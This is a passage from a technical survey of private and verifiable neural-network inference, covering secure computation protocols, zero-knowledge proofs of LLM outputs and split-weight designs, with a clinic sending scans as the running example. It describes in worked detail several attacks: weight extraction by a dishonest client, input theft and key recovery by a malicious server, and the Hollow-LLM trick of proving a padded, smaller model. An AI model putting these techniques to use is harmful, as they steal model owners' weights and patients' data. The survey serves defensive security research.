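On a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Gazelle took 3.6 seconds per image and exchanged 0.3 GB. MiniONN, the most efficient of the comparable earlier systems, took 72 seconds and 6.2 GB. Delphi (2020) improved on Gazelle by moving the homomorphic encryption to a preparation phase before the input arrives, while CrypTFlow2 (2020) and Cheetah (2022) did so by using faster comparison protocols built on oblivious transfer.

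All of these systems assume semi-honest parties, and none provides integrity, so a malicious server can return any diagnosis it likes.

### A client that shifts its shares

The model's privacy also depends on the client's honesty. In step 4, the server cannot tell whether the client enters (2, 6) or something else, because every share looks random. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) showed in *Muse* that a dishonest client can exploit this to recover the weights.

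Suppose the client adds a large constant C to its share before the ReLU and subtracts C afterwards. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the result is (y + C) − C = y, and the non-linear step has no effect. If the client does this at every layer, the network becomes a linear system, and the client can find its coefficients by solving equations.

The client can also use a large negative constant to set every output of the ReLU to zero, then write any values it likes into its share. Suppose the last layer has 512 inputs and produces scores for 10 classes. The client first sets all 512 inputs to zero and reads the layer's 10 biases from the scores. It then sets one input at a time to 1, learning 10 weights from each query. After 513 queries, it has all 5,130 weights and biases in the layer.

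The attack of Lehmkuhl and colleagues needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only ordinary inputs and outputs. According to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), the attack takes about one query for every n parameters, where n is the number of classes. A client could therefore make an exact copy of a network with a million weights and 10 classes in about 100,000 queries.

A server can make this harder by returning only the winning class, but Chen and Fan show that the weights still leak. Their client starts from an input for which two classes are tied. To measure a positive activation y, it subtracts some amount η before the ReLU and adds η back afterwards. The two changes cancel as long as η is smaller than y, but a larger η breaks the tie, so the client can find y by trying different values of η. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, this took fewer than 50 queries per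 parameter, with an average error below 0.03%. The network has more than 11 million parameters, so a full copy could take about 550 million queries. For a network with 10 classes, hiding the scores multiplies the number of queries per parameter by up to 500, and a limit on queries per client would probably stop the attack.

Muse is also the name of the defence. The server attaches a tag to each share that it gives the client,

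M = K + Δ·x,

where x is the share and K and Δ are random numbers that only the server knows. Modulo 7, with K = 2 and Δ = 3, the share 5 gets the tag 2 + 15 = 17 = 3. A client that wants to enter 6 instead needs the tag 2 + 18 = 20 = 6. It would have to raise the tag by Δ, which it can only guess, and in a large field the guess almost always fails. The client can obtain the garbled-circuit labels for a share only if the tag is correct.

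With this defence, the online phase takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in the equivalent semi-honest protocol and uses 1.4 times the communication. The overhead is larger in the preparation phase, where Lehmkuhl and colleagues report about 20 times the communication of Delphi. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues later designed SIMC (2022), a more efficient protocol for the same purpose. Both protocols still assume a semi-honest server.

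### A server that reads the scan and returns the right answer

A malicious server can compromise the clinic's privacy as well as the integrity of the result. *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Delphi that the client cannot detect. In Delphi, the client supplies the mask r for each non-linear step, and the server garbles a circuit that computes f(x) − r and receives the masked result. A malicious server supplies the 0 label for every bit of r, regardless of the bit's value. The circuit then computes f(x) − 0, so the server receives the activations unmasked.

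The server still has to give the clinic a plausible answer. It computes the rest of the network on the stolen activations, which gives the correct output z. In the last linear layer, it replaces the weights with zeros, so the two parties' shares add up to zero. It then adds z to its own share, so the clinic receives the correct diagnosis.

CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah have a similar weakness in their oblivious transfers. The receiver sends two public keys and is supposed to know the secret key for only one of them. A dishonest receiver can generate both key pairs and decrypt both of the sender's messages. In one step the server is the receiver, so it can learn the client's input to that step without affecting the result.

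The attack on Delphi would not work against Gazelle, because Gazelle's client encrypts its share before returning it. But a malicious server that builds the circuits could rig one to produce nonsense only when a particular activation is positive, then try to infer from the clinic's reaction whether it was.

### What the client reveals by reacting

This last attack works against any form of encrypted inference. Since the server can compute on the encrypted scan, it can make the result depend on any property of the scan. For instance, it could return the correct probability of pneumonia if a certain pixel is dark and a probability of 740% if the pixel is bright. The clinic's software decrypts 740%, treats it as a transmission error and sends the scan again. From the second request, the server learns one bit about the pixel without breaking the encryption. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, it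 can find the exact value in eight steps by halving the range each time.

In the earlier example of a scan encrypted pixel by pixel, the leak came from an integrity check. Here the clinic has no check, but it can still leak information by responding in an ordinary way to a strange result. *Securing FHE keys from Reaction-based Attacks* gives the example of an encrypted database that returns rows and a row count. A server can return the right rows with a false count, and the client leaks information when it asks the server to run the query again.

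The paper also considers attacks on the decryption key. Decryption fails when the noise in a ciphertext exceeds a limit. A server can add noise in small steps until the client reacts to a failed decryption, and so measure how much noise the ciphertext contained at the start. If the server also knows the encrypted message, each measurement gives it a linear equation in the secret key. With enough equations, it can recover the key and read every scan the clinic has encrypted with it.

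A clinic can guard against these attacks by never showing the server whether a result made sense, but this will be hard to keep up when it needs a diagnosis. The alternative is to check the server's work in a way that does not depend on the scan, so that the clinic rejects every false result in the same way. If reliable, this check would protect the scan's privacy as well as the answer's correctness.

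### Mixing in scans with known answers

The simplest check needs no new cryptography. In *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the client sends B copies of each of its R scans, mixed in random order with T public scans whose diagnoses it already knows. The client and server run a semi-honest protocol on every item. The client rejects the whole batch if copies of any scan give different results or if accuracy on the public scans falls below a threshold.

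To falsify one diagnosis, the server must change every copy of that scan and nothing else. With one scan in two copies and two public scans, it has to pick the right two items out of four. There are six pairs, so it succeeds with probability 1/6. In general, if T is at least B,

Pr[the server succeeds] ≤ R / C(RB + T, B),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For R = 512, B = 5 and T = 100, the bound is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹³, which is below the usual target of 2⁻⁴⁰.

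Large batches need fewer copies of each scan. The table shows the resources needed to reach 2⁻⁴⁰ with 100 public images when running the image classifier ResNet50 over a connection with a 40-millisecond delay.

| Scans in the batch | Copies of each | Protocol runs per scan | Minutes per scan | Data per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 34.2 | 39.9 GiB |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 19.7 GiB |
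| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 13.2 GiB |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 10.1 GiB |

Dong and colleagues compare these figures with an unchecked run of CrypTFlow2, which took 10.2 minutes and 26.7 GiB. Fusion ran on Cheetah, which is much faster than CrypTFlow2, so with 512 scans it appears to use fewer resources than the unchecked run, even though it takes 5.2 times as many runs as Cheetah alone. The clinic also cannot trust any result until the batch is complete, which takes about 74 hours for 512 scans at 8.7 minutes each.

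The bound of 2⁻⁴⁰ applies to a server that cheats on only some items. A provider that runs every item through a network that needs less computation will give consistent answers for all copies, so only the accuracy test can catch it. If the threshold is 95 correct answers out of 100 and the substitute is right 93% of the time, it passes with a probability of about 29%. Fusion can therefore show that a model is roughly as accurate as promised, but not that the provider ran the promised model. The method also needs questions with a single known answer, so it suits a classifier better than a model that writes referral letters.

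Fusion's privacy claim has a more serious problem. Dong and colleagues state that the scans stay private from a malicious server, but their proof treats the underlying protocol as an ideal trusted party. Cheetah, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 can replace that party only if the server is semi-honest. Chen and colleagues point out that a server can use the attacks described above to read the scans and still return correct results, which pass both of Fusion's tests.

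Conan, their own system, closes this gap with more computationally demanding cryptography. The server commits to its weights and proves in zero knowledge that the committed network reaches the claimed accuracy on test data of the client's choice. The two parties then evaluate the network with a protocol that is secure against a malicious server, using tags like those in Muse but with the client's and server's roles reversed. The client must be semi-honest. Over a connection with a 40-millisecond delay, running a seven-layer network on one CIFAR-10 image took about 76 seconds, after a one-time preparation of less than 75 seconds. On a faster connection, Conan was 67 times as fast as Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that protects against malicious parties on both sides.

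### Hidden tests and proofs for encrypted data

The client can also hide the test cases inside the ciphertext. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (2022) introduced VERITAS, a software library that does this. The client encrypts its data together with random values for which it has already computed the correct results, then checks the server's results for those values after decryption. By default, the server gets no feedback about the check. The overhead is low by the standards of the field, ranging from almost nothing to a factor in the tens, depending on the computation.

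VERITAS is also broken, as *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) shows with attacks that get false results past its encodings every time. Hidden tests catch cheating only if the server has to process them like real data, and a server that can compute freely on ciphertexts has many ways to avoid doing so. A clinic that adopted VERITAS for its low overhead would have no integrity guarantee against a server that uses these attacks.

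A proof of the server's computation does not depend on hiding anything from the server. *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Neural Network Inference Service* (Riasi, Guajardo and Hoang, 2024) combines additively homomorphic encryption with a short proof that the server evaluated the network correctly on the encrypted image. The proof concerns ciphertexts that the server already has, so the client's decision to accept or reject it can be independent of the image. This kind of check prevents the client's reaction from leaking information about the image.

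The proof is difficult because it has to cover a large number of operations. The ciphertexts are points on an elliptic curve, and multiplying one encrypted number by one weight takes a chain of operations on such points. In vPIN, Riasi and colleagues reduce the work with a random check of matrix products and a curve whose arithmetic fits the proof system. They tested vPIN on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. They leave the privacy of the server's model to future work, arguing that a client could extract the model from the outputs even if the proof revealed nothing.

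Each method therefore lacks a different protection. Muse protects the model from a malicious client but assumes a semi-honest server, while Conan allows for a malicious server but assumes a semi-honest client. vPIN gives the client integrity and input privacy but is not designed to hide the model.

### Encrypted language models in 2025 and 2026

Language models take much more computation and communication to run this way, partly because of their non-linear steps. According to Chen and colleagues, a single exponential, division or reciprocal square root takes 3,000 to 11,000 multiplication gates, whereas ReLU needs little more than a comparison. They cite BumbleBee (2025) as the best two-party protocol for large language models. It took 13.87 minutes and 5.64 GB of communication to produce one token with LLaMA-7B from an eight-token prompt. At that rate, generating a 300-token referral letter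 would take almost three days and 1.7 TB, even with both parties assumed to be semi-honest. Protocols that use two non-colluding servers, such as SIGMA or the one by Gupta and colleagues, avoid much of this overhead.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to fully homomorphic encryption and runs it on several GPUs. The client sends an encrypted query, and the server evaluates the network on it without further help. The client never holds shares of the intermediate values, so it cannot shift them as in the Muse attack. But the server has to approximate every non-linear step with a polynomial, and it has to clear the noise by bootstrapping because the client does not re-encrypt the values. Cerium is the first GPU system to bootstrap in under 10 milliseconds.

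Memory was the other obstacle. In the form the encryption requires, the data for Llama3-8B would take up 112 TB. Jayashankar and colleagues used a regularity in the encoding to reduce the memory needed for large models by a factor of more than 100. Cerium runs BERT-Base, a text classifier with about 110 million parameters, in about 8 seconds, nine times as fast as the best earlier GPU system. With Llama3-8B, it takes 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first token, the first such result for a model of that size. Even if each later token took only a tenth as long, a 300-token letter would take more than 20 minutes.

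Jayashankar and colleagues use a threat model no stronger than Gazelle's. They assume that both parties follow the protocol, and they explicitly exclude wrong results from a malicious server. They also exclude model stealing through the outputs, and metadata such as the input length, the number of tokens in the reply and the model's identity.

Cerium's server also holds the weights unencrypted, so the model's owner must run the server or trust whoever does. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, consider an owner who hires a third party to run the server. They describe an attack in which the hired server steals the model undetectably, even under a multi-key encryption scheme that blocks simple collusion between server and client. Their countermeasure also protects the client's data if the owner and the server collude. For a network with 32,000 parameters, about 1/250,000 the size of Llama3-8B,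 it fails with a probability of 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ and reduces the number of inputs that fit in a batch by 0.2%.

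## Proofs of the output with secret weights (DeepProve, FlashProve and the Hollow-LLM attack)

Encrypted inference hides the clinic's scan but usually leaves the clinic unable to check the diagnosis. Proof systems for neural networks let the clinic check the output, but the server sees the scan. The server runs its secret network on the scan and returns the output with a proof that it came from the network the server committed to. The clinic can check this proof without the weights or trusted hardware.

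### SafetyNets and the sum-check protocol

The first proofs of this kind, in *SafetyNets*, guarantee only integrity, because both sides know the weights and the client sends its inputs unencrypted. Ghodsi and colleagues tested the system on networks of three and four layers that recognise handwritten digits and speech. These networks square their activations instead of applying ReLU, and they have to add up the activations in each region, where an image classifier would normally keep the largest. The client computes the last step, which turns scores into probabilities.

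The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a client verify a long sum without adding it up. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum. Take the earlier example modulo 7, in which M has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), x = (1, 2), and the correct product is y = (0, 3). If we number the rows and columns from 0, these polynomials pass through all the entries:

M(i, j) = 1 + i + 2j, X(j) = 1 + j, Y(i) = 3i.

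For instance, M(1, 0) = 2 is the first entry of the second row. The equation y = Mx becomes

Y(i) = M(i, 0)·X(0) + M(i, 1)·X(1),

which holds for all seven values of i and not only for the two real rows. The client uses the extra values as places to test the server:

1. The client picks i at random, say i = 3, and computes Y(3) = 9 = 2 from the server's answer.
2. The server now has to show that g(0) + g(1) = 2, where g(j) = M(3, j)·X(j). It sends the polynomial g(j) = 4 + 6j + 2j².
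3. The client checks the sum: g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 12 = 16 = 2.
4. The client picks j at random, say j = 2, and computes g(2) = 24 = 3. It compares this with M(3, 2)·X(2) = 1·3 = 3 and accepts.

Suppose the server returns (1, 3) instead. The client's polynomial is then Y(i) = 1 + 2i, and Y(3) = 7 = 0. The true g adds up to 2, so the server has to send a false one, such as 6 + 2j, which adds up to 6 + 8 = 14 = 0 and passes step 3. But 6 + 2j agrees with the true g only at j = 2 and j = 3, so the client accepts it in two cases out of seven. No other false polynomial does better, because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree in at most two places. The server also succeeds if the client picks i = 1 in step 1, because the false Y and the true one agree there and the server can answer the remaining steps truthfully. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/7 + 2/7 = 3/7.

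A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 12 binary digits for a row number and 12 for a column number. Its polynomial has one variable for each digit, and the protocol runs for 12 rounds, each halving the number of terms in the sum. By the same reasoning, the error is at most 12/p for the random row and 2/p for each round, or 36/p in total. This is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the prime that Ghodsi and colleagues mention. Their looser bound for a whole network and a batch of inputs is below 2⁻³⁰.

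Step 4 requires X(2), which the client can compute if x is its own input. If x is the output of an earlier layer, the client does not have it, so the claim that X(2) = 3 becomes the starting point of another sum-check for that layer, and so on back to the scan. The squaring steps use a similar sum-check with polynomials of degree 3. Because the activations never leave the server, client and server exchange less than 8 kB, whereas Slalom and Maverick send the result of every matrix product.

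The client also has to compute M(3, 2), which for a real matrix means reading every weight. That is about as much work as multiplying M by one vector, so the client saves work only on a batch of inputs, for which it reads the weights once. With batches, the client in these tests needed 8 to 80 times less time than it would have needed to run the network itself, and the proof added under 5% to the server's work. If any answer is wrong, the client rejects the whole batch.

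### What changes when the weights are secret

A client that does not know the weights cannot compute M(3, 2) for step 4, so the server has to supply the number and prove that it was computed from the committed matrix. In *Sable*, for instance, the server extends the weights with a Reed–Solomon code. It then hashes the pieces, hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This value, the Merkle root, is the commitment. To open it at a random point, the server reveals a few randomly chosen positions of the encoded weights and the hashes that link them to the root. As in Maverick, the code spreads any difference over many positions, so checking a few is enough to catch a false value.

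Keeping the weights secret also weakens the statement being proved. SafetyNets proves that "F gives y on x", for an F that the client knows. With secret weights, the proof shows only that "some weights matching this commitment give y on x". The commitment has to exist before the input does, for the reasons given with the definitions.

An opening is not yet zero-knowledge. In the example, a client that learns M(3, 2) = 1 has learned a linear equation about the four secret weights a, b, c and d:

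2a + 3b + 4c + 6d = 1.

Three more independent equations would give the client the whole matrix. About 19,000 *Sable* proofs leak all the weights in the same way. To prevent this, a server can put random values into the committed data and add random polynomials to the ones it sends during the sum-check, so that the client sees only masked values. According to *Sable*, both techniques are standard, but combining them with a prover that processes a large model in pieces needs its own analysis.

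### Lookup arguments for softmax and normalisation

Sum-check handles sums and products, but a language model has several steps that are neither. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Normalisation divides a list of activations by a measure of their typical size, which involves a square root. Provers handle both with lookup tables, which list every allowed input with its correct output. A lookup argument shows that each input-output pair used in the computation is in the table.

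One widely used lookup argument, LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. After random coefficients have turned each pair into a single number, the server shows that

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σₜ mₜ/(Z − t)

at a random point Z. The aᵢ are the pairs that the server used, t runs over the table, and mₜ is the number of times that the server used entry t. If the server used a pair that is not in the table, the left side contains a fraction that nothing on the right can cancel, and the two sides almost certainly differ at Z.

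Modulo 7, a server can escape detection by using the same false pair seven times, because this adds 7/(Z − a), which is zero, to the left side. A LogUp argument modulo a prime p is therefore safe only for fewer than p lookups, or about 2 billion with a 31-bit prime. Running Qwen2.5-32B on a text of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, so *Sable* divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰.

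*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and uses lookup tables with 65,536 entries. For softmax, the prover looks up the exponentials and proves each division c = a/b by showing that b·c = a. For normalisation, it computes the sum of squares by ordinary arithmetic and looks up only the reciprocal square root. These approximations changed perplexity by less than 10⁻⁴ in six combinations of models and texts.

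Multiplying back is not enough to check a division in a finite field. Modulo 7, a server could claim that 1 divided by 3 is 5, since 3·5 = 15 ≡ 1. *Sable* therefore limits every intermediate value so that both sides of each equation stay below the prime. An equation that holds in the field then also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

### Removing the interaction

In the sum-check example, the client had to be online to choose i and j. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the client's random choices with a hash of everything the server has sent so far. The server can then write the whole proof alone, and anybody can check it later by recomputing the hashes. The client is still protected because the server has to fix its polynomial before it can find out where it will be tested.

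But the server can now test false polynomials in private. In the example, it could try one after another until the hash happened to select a point where the false and true polynomials agree, which would take 3.5 attempts on average. Real systems need a far smaller error. *Sable* reaches 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, partly by making each attempt take more computation. A server that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would then succeed with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴³.

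These calculations treat the hash as a random function, while a real hash function is a short public program. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the difference can matter for a widely used proof system based on GKR, the layer-by-layer use of sum-check on which SafetyNets also builds. For any hash function, they can construct a computation for which a server can produce an accepted proof of a false output. The computation contains the hash function, so it can compute its own test point. They can also take any given computation and build a rigged version that computes the same function. An ordinary transformer contains no hash function, so the attack does not apply directly. Still, a client should check the exact list of operations that the proof covers, because a rigged list can also compute the right function.

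### From one forward pass to whole replies

*zkLLM* (2024) was the first of these systems to reach models with billions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that it takes 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues report 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify, with a 183 kB proof. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves GPT-2, a much smaller model, in under 25 seconds on an ordinary server without a GPU.

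Neither result proves a complete reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular components, such as softmax. The DeepProve system proves every token of a reply. A naive proof would repeat the token-by-token loop, with a longer text each time. DeepProve instead starts from the finished reply. A transformer can process all positions of a known text at once and score every possible next token at each position, so the prover only needs to show that every token in the reply was the right choice given the tokens before it.

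DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At those rates, proving a 300-token referral letter would take about 1.7 minutes with GPT-2 and 3.5 minutes with Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 model used here has only 270 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Qwen3-32B. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

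### FlashProve and Sable

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve proves inference for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick while hiding the weights.

These performance figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. On one H100, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a client checks it in about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds with one. Per GPU, proving takes about 72 times as long as ordinary inference, and about 94 times under the heaviest load.

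The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens that the prover processes, most of which are the text before the answer. By default, as *Sable* explains, a proof covers only one new token, the most likely successor of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. In batches of 24, each such proof takes about 9 seconds of GPU time. The 58.8 seconds that Merbaum and colleagues cite is probably the time for a single request outside a batch. Proving a 300-token letter one token at a time would take about 47 minutes and produce 5.6 GB of proofs. An optional mode checks all the tokens of a stored reply together, but by a looser standard than whether each was the most likely choice. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and a server can cut a reply short without invalidating the proof.

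The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. After that the server needs a new one, presumably because every opening uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights.

Anthropic's team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, along with a slow verifier that accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The faster verifier gave the same result on every test proof. But the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the protocol separately, and Pogorelec notes that the team does not guarantee that they match. No part of the prover is formally verified. This matters little for the clinic, since a faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a wrong answer. It matters more for the model's owner, because a mistake in the masking could leak the weights.

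*Sable* hides less but proves more about each reply. Its proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and random sampling from a seed the client helps choose. Proving a 4,096-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and costs about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof is 134.8 MiB, which may suit an auditor but is a lot to attach to every letter.

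| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Time to check | What the proof covers | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | one A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 2.4 s for a 7-billion-parameter model | one forward pass, or parts of it | yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | processor only | 22 s | — | one token | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | processor only | 0.7 s per token | 1 to 3.7 s | whole reply | yes |
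| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 | 9 s per request, in batches | 17 to 21 s | one token by default | yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | whole reply, with sampling and stopping | no |

The models, text lengths and security levels differ too much for a ranking. Xia and colleagues also list a figure from a vendor's blog post, 53 tokens per second for a system called Attestable with Gemma 4 31B on one H100. *Sable* processes about 44 tokens per second when proving inference on one 4,096-token sequence with a model of similar size.

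### Why proofs are expensive, and what exactness costs

SafetyNets added less than 5% to the server's work, so sum-check on matrix products cannot explain why modern proofs take 40 to 90 times as much work as inference. In *Sable*, nearly all the work goes into commitments, lookups and checks on individual values. SafetyNets needed no lookups, because its activation function was squaring, which is already arithmetic, and no commitments, because the client could compute what it needed from the weights and the input. A modern prover also has to commit to intermediate values, about 600 billion of them for one sequence of 16,384 tokens. Xia and colleagues add that GPUs are built for fast low-precision multiplication, while proofs require exact arithmetic in a field. Until very recently, provers did not use the GPU's fastest circuits.

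A proof also needs an exactly defined function, so these systems prove a whole-number version of the model. On a standard test text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity 8.3% above the original's and the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The difference was smaller on exam questions. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.6 percentage points below the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

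If the provider serves the ordinary floating-point model but proves the whole-number one, their outputs will sometimes differ, and then even an honest provider cannot prove the output it served. The provider therefore has to serve the whole-number model. *Sable* includes software for this, which generates text about as fast as a common 8-bit format for one user and at 79% of that format's speed for 32 simultaneous users. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves randomly sampled parts of the floating-point computation.

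### The prover reads the prompt

None of these systems gives the clinic input privacy, because the server needs the prompt and every intermediate value of the computation to generate the proof. Wang states that NanoZK hides the weights and activations from whoever checks the proof, but that the provider sees the prompt, as in any hosted service.

Zero knowledge can protect the clinic's data from other people, though. In NanoZK, the proof can refer to a commitment to the input instead of the input itself, so a clinic could show a regulator that an approved classifier produced a diagnosis without handing over the scan. Without zero knowledge, the proof itself may leak data. If a server using Sable proves several clients' requests as one batch, everyone who receives the proof learns something about the other clients' prompts.

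Hiding the prompt from the prover as well would require a proof about encrypted data. vPIN produces such proofs, but Riasi and colleagues tested it only on very small images. None of the systems in the table is therefore enough on its own for a clinic that must keep its notes secret from the provider.

### The Hollow-LLM attack

Suppose the provider advertises a language model with 64 layers, commits to its secret weights and proves every answer. Even if the clinic verifies the proofs, it cannot conclude that it is getting the work of a 64-layer model, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows.

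A transformer layer adds two corrections to the activations X that enter it. The first comes from attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the second from a small network applied to each token separately:

X′ = X + H·W_O,

X″ = X′ + φ(N(X′)·W₁)·W₂.

Here H is the result of the attention step, N is normalisation, φ is a non-linear function, and the Ws are weight matrices. If the provider sets W_O and W₂ to zero, both corrections are zero and the layer outputs its input unchanged, whatever its other weights are.

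The provider can therefore take a 32-layer model, insert 32 of these empty layers, and commit to the result. When it answers the clinic, it runs only the 32 real layers, which takes about half the computation of running all 64. To produce a proof, it fills in the values for all 64 layers, and every equation holds. Gong and colleagues call the inserted values ghost weights. The provider does not need to train anything, and the answers are exactly those of the 32-layer model.

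The same trick works for width. Suppose the real model has activations x and a weight matrix W. The provider declares activations twice as long and fills them with two copies, (x, x). It places W twice along the diagonal of a matrix with twice as many rows and columns, and puts zeros everywhere else. The output is (Wx, Wx). Normalisation keeps the two copies identical, because repeating a list doesn't change its average or spread. The declared matrix has four times as many weights as W, but the provider computes only Wx.

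The proof is still sound. It shows that some weights matching the commitment give y on x in the declared architecture, which is true. The scheme also still has t-integrity as defined earlier, since F is the committed network and the clinic receives F(x). The commitment prevents the provider from switching to other weights after seeing the clinic's notes, but it does not establish where the weights came from, whether they are any good, or how much computation the provider needs to get from x to y. Careless clients are not the only ones who misunderstand this. Gong and colleagues quote a glossary by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware, which says that such a certificate confirms "model size and parameters".

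The attack saves more money when the provider has to prove fewer of its answers. In the setting that Gong and colleagues describe, the provider may return most answers without a proof and prove only those selected for audit. Halving the cost of inference then nearly halves the total cost. If every answer came with a proof at 72 times the cost of inference, halving the cost of inference would save less than 1% of the total. The provider could still charge the price of the larger model, so it would still have an incentive to exaggerate the model's size.

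### Tying the commitment to a real model

Requiring the provider to also prove that none of its matrices is zero would not help much, because there are too many other ways to make weights useless to list and forbid them all. For example, inside the small network of each layer, the provider can give two units the same input weights and opposite output weights, w and −w. Both units compute the same value v, so their contributions v·w and −v·w cancel. A layer made up of such pairs contributes nothing, although none of its weights has to be zero, and the provider can skip it as before.

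Publishing the weights solves the problem, because anyone can recompute the commitment from the files, as with *Sable*, and look for empty layers. But the provider then has no secret weights to protect, so the clinic can use Maverick, whose checks are much faster than a proof.

If the weights have to stay secret, an outside evaluator whom the clinic trusts could receive the model under a confidentiality agreement, test it, compute the commitment from the same files and publish the commitment with the test results. Every later proof then ties an answer to the model that the evaluator tested, so the clinic has to trust the evaluator only once. Pogorelec points out that evaluators need this link too, because they otherwise cannot confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

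The provider can also prove test results directly, with no third party reading the weights. After the commitment is public, the clinic, or a group of clinics, sends questions with known answers, and the provider returns its answers with proofs. Conan does something similar for image classifiers. A hollow model scores only as well as the small model inside it. At FlashProve's speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about two and a half hours. When the answer is one letter, the provider needs to prove only one token per question. The questions must be new, since a provider that knew them before it committed could have trained a small model to answer them. The test doesn't show how large the model is, but size matters little to a clinic that wants good referral letters.

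## Hiding the model from the machine that runs it (SLIP, 2025)

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from the clinic because the provider owns the model and runs the machine. This doesn't work when a company's model has to run on hardware that somebody else controls. Suppose a vendor sells the clinic a pneumonia classifier that runs on the clinic's own workstation. The vendor wants the workstation to do nearly all the computing but doesn't want anyone at the clinic to copy the weights.

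SLIP, a design from Microsoft, splits inference between the workstation and a trusted machine that the vendor controls, such as a cloud server. The vendor (the owner) acts as the client because it hands work to a machine it does not trust, and the workstation (the device) acts as the server. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *SLIP* and tested it on language models. Jain and colleagues (2025) supplied the definitions and proofs.

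SLIP does not provide input privacy. Both parties see the input x, and the owner also sees the activations of every layer its machine helps to compute. A clinic that runs the classifier on its own workstation would still reveal its scans to the vendor.

### Why splitting the weights is not enough

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has rows (11, 9) and (9, 11). The owner splits it into W = K + D, keeps K, whose rows are both (10, 10), and gives D, whose rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), to the device. For activations a, the device computes Da and the owner computes Ka. The owner adds the two, applies the non-linear step and sends the result to the device as the next layer's input.

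The device never sees K, but it sees what goes into the layer and what comes out. Suppose it observes that (1, 2) becomes (29, 31) and (1, 1) becomes (20, 20). The first row (w₁, w₂) of W must then satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 29 and w₁ + w₂ = 20,

so w₂ = 9 and w₁ = 11. The second row follows in the same way, and subtracting D gives K.

Attacking a layer with 4,096 inputs takes 4,096 independent observations. A language model produces one per token, so fourteen 300-token referral letters would be enough. ReLU slows the attack, because an output of zero shows only that the value before ReLU was not positive. If half the outputs are zero, the device needs about twice as many observations.

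### Splitting by singular values

SLIP chooses K by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output, with a strength called its singular value. In the example, K responds to the sum of the two activations with strength 20, and D responds to their difference with strength 2.

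In the language models that Refael and colleagues examined, the singular values of important layers fall steeply, so a few components account for much of what a matrix does. The owner keeps the k strongest components, for instance 50 out of 4,096, and gives the device the rest. Computing the owner's product, Ka, takes about 410,000 multiplications, compared with nearly 17 million for the full product, Wa. For some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components in a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands.

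Refael and colleagues prove that keeping just one component from the device does not hide the model. Different components always have perpendicular input patterns and perpendicular output patterns. In the example, D responds only to the difference of the activations, so K must respond to their sum. The device can then calculate K's strength, 20, from a few queries.

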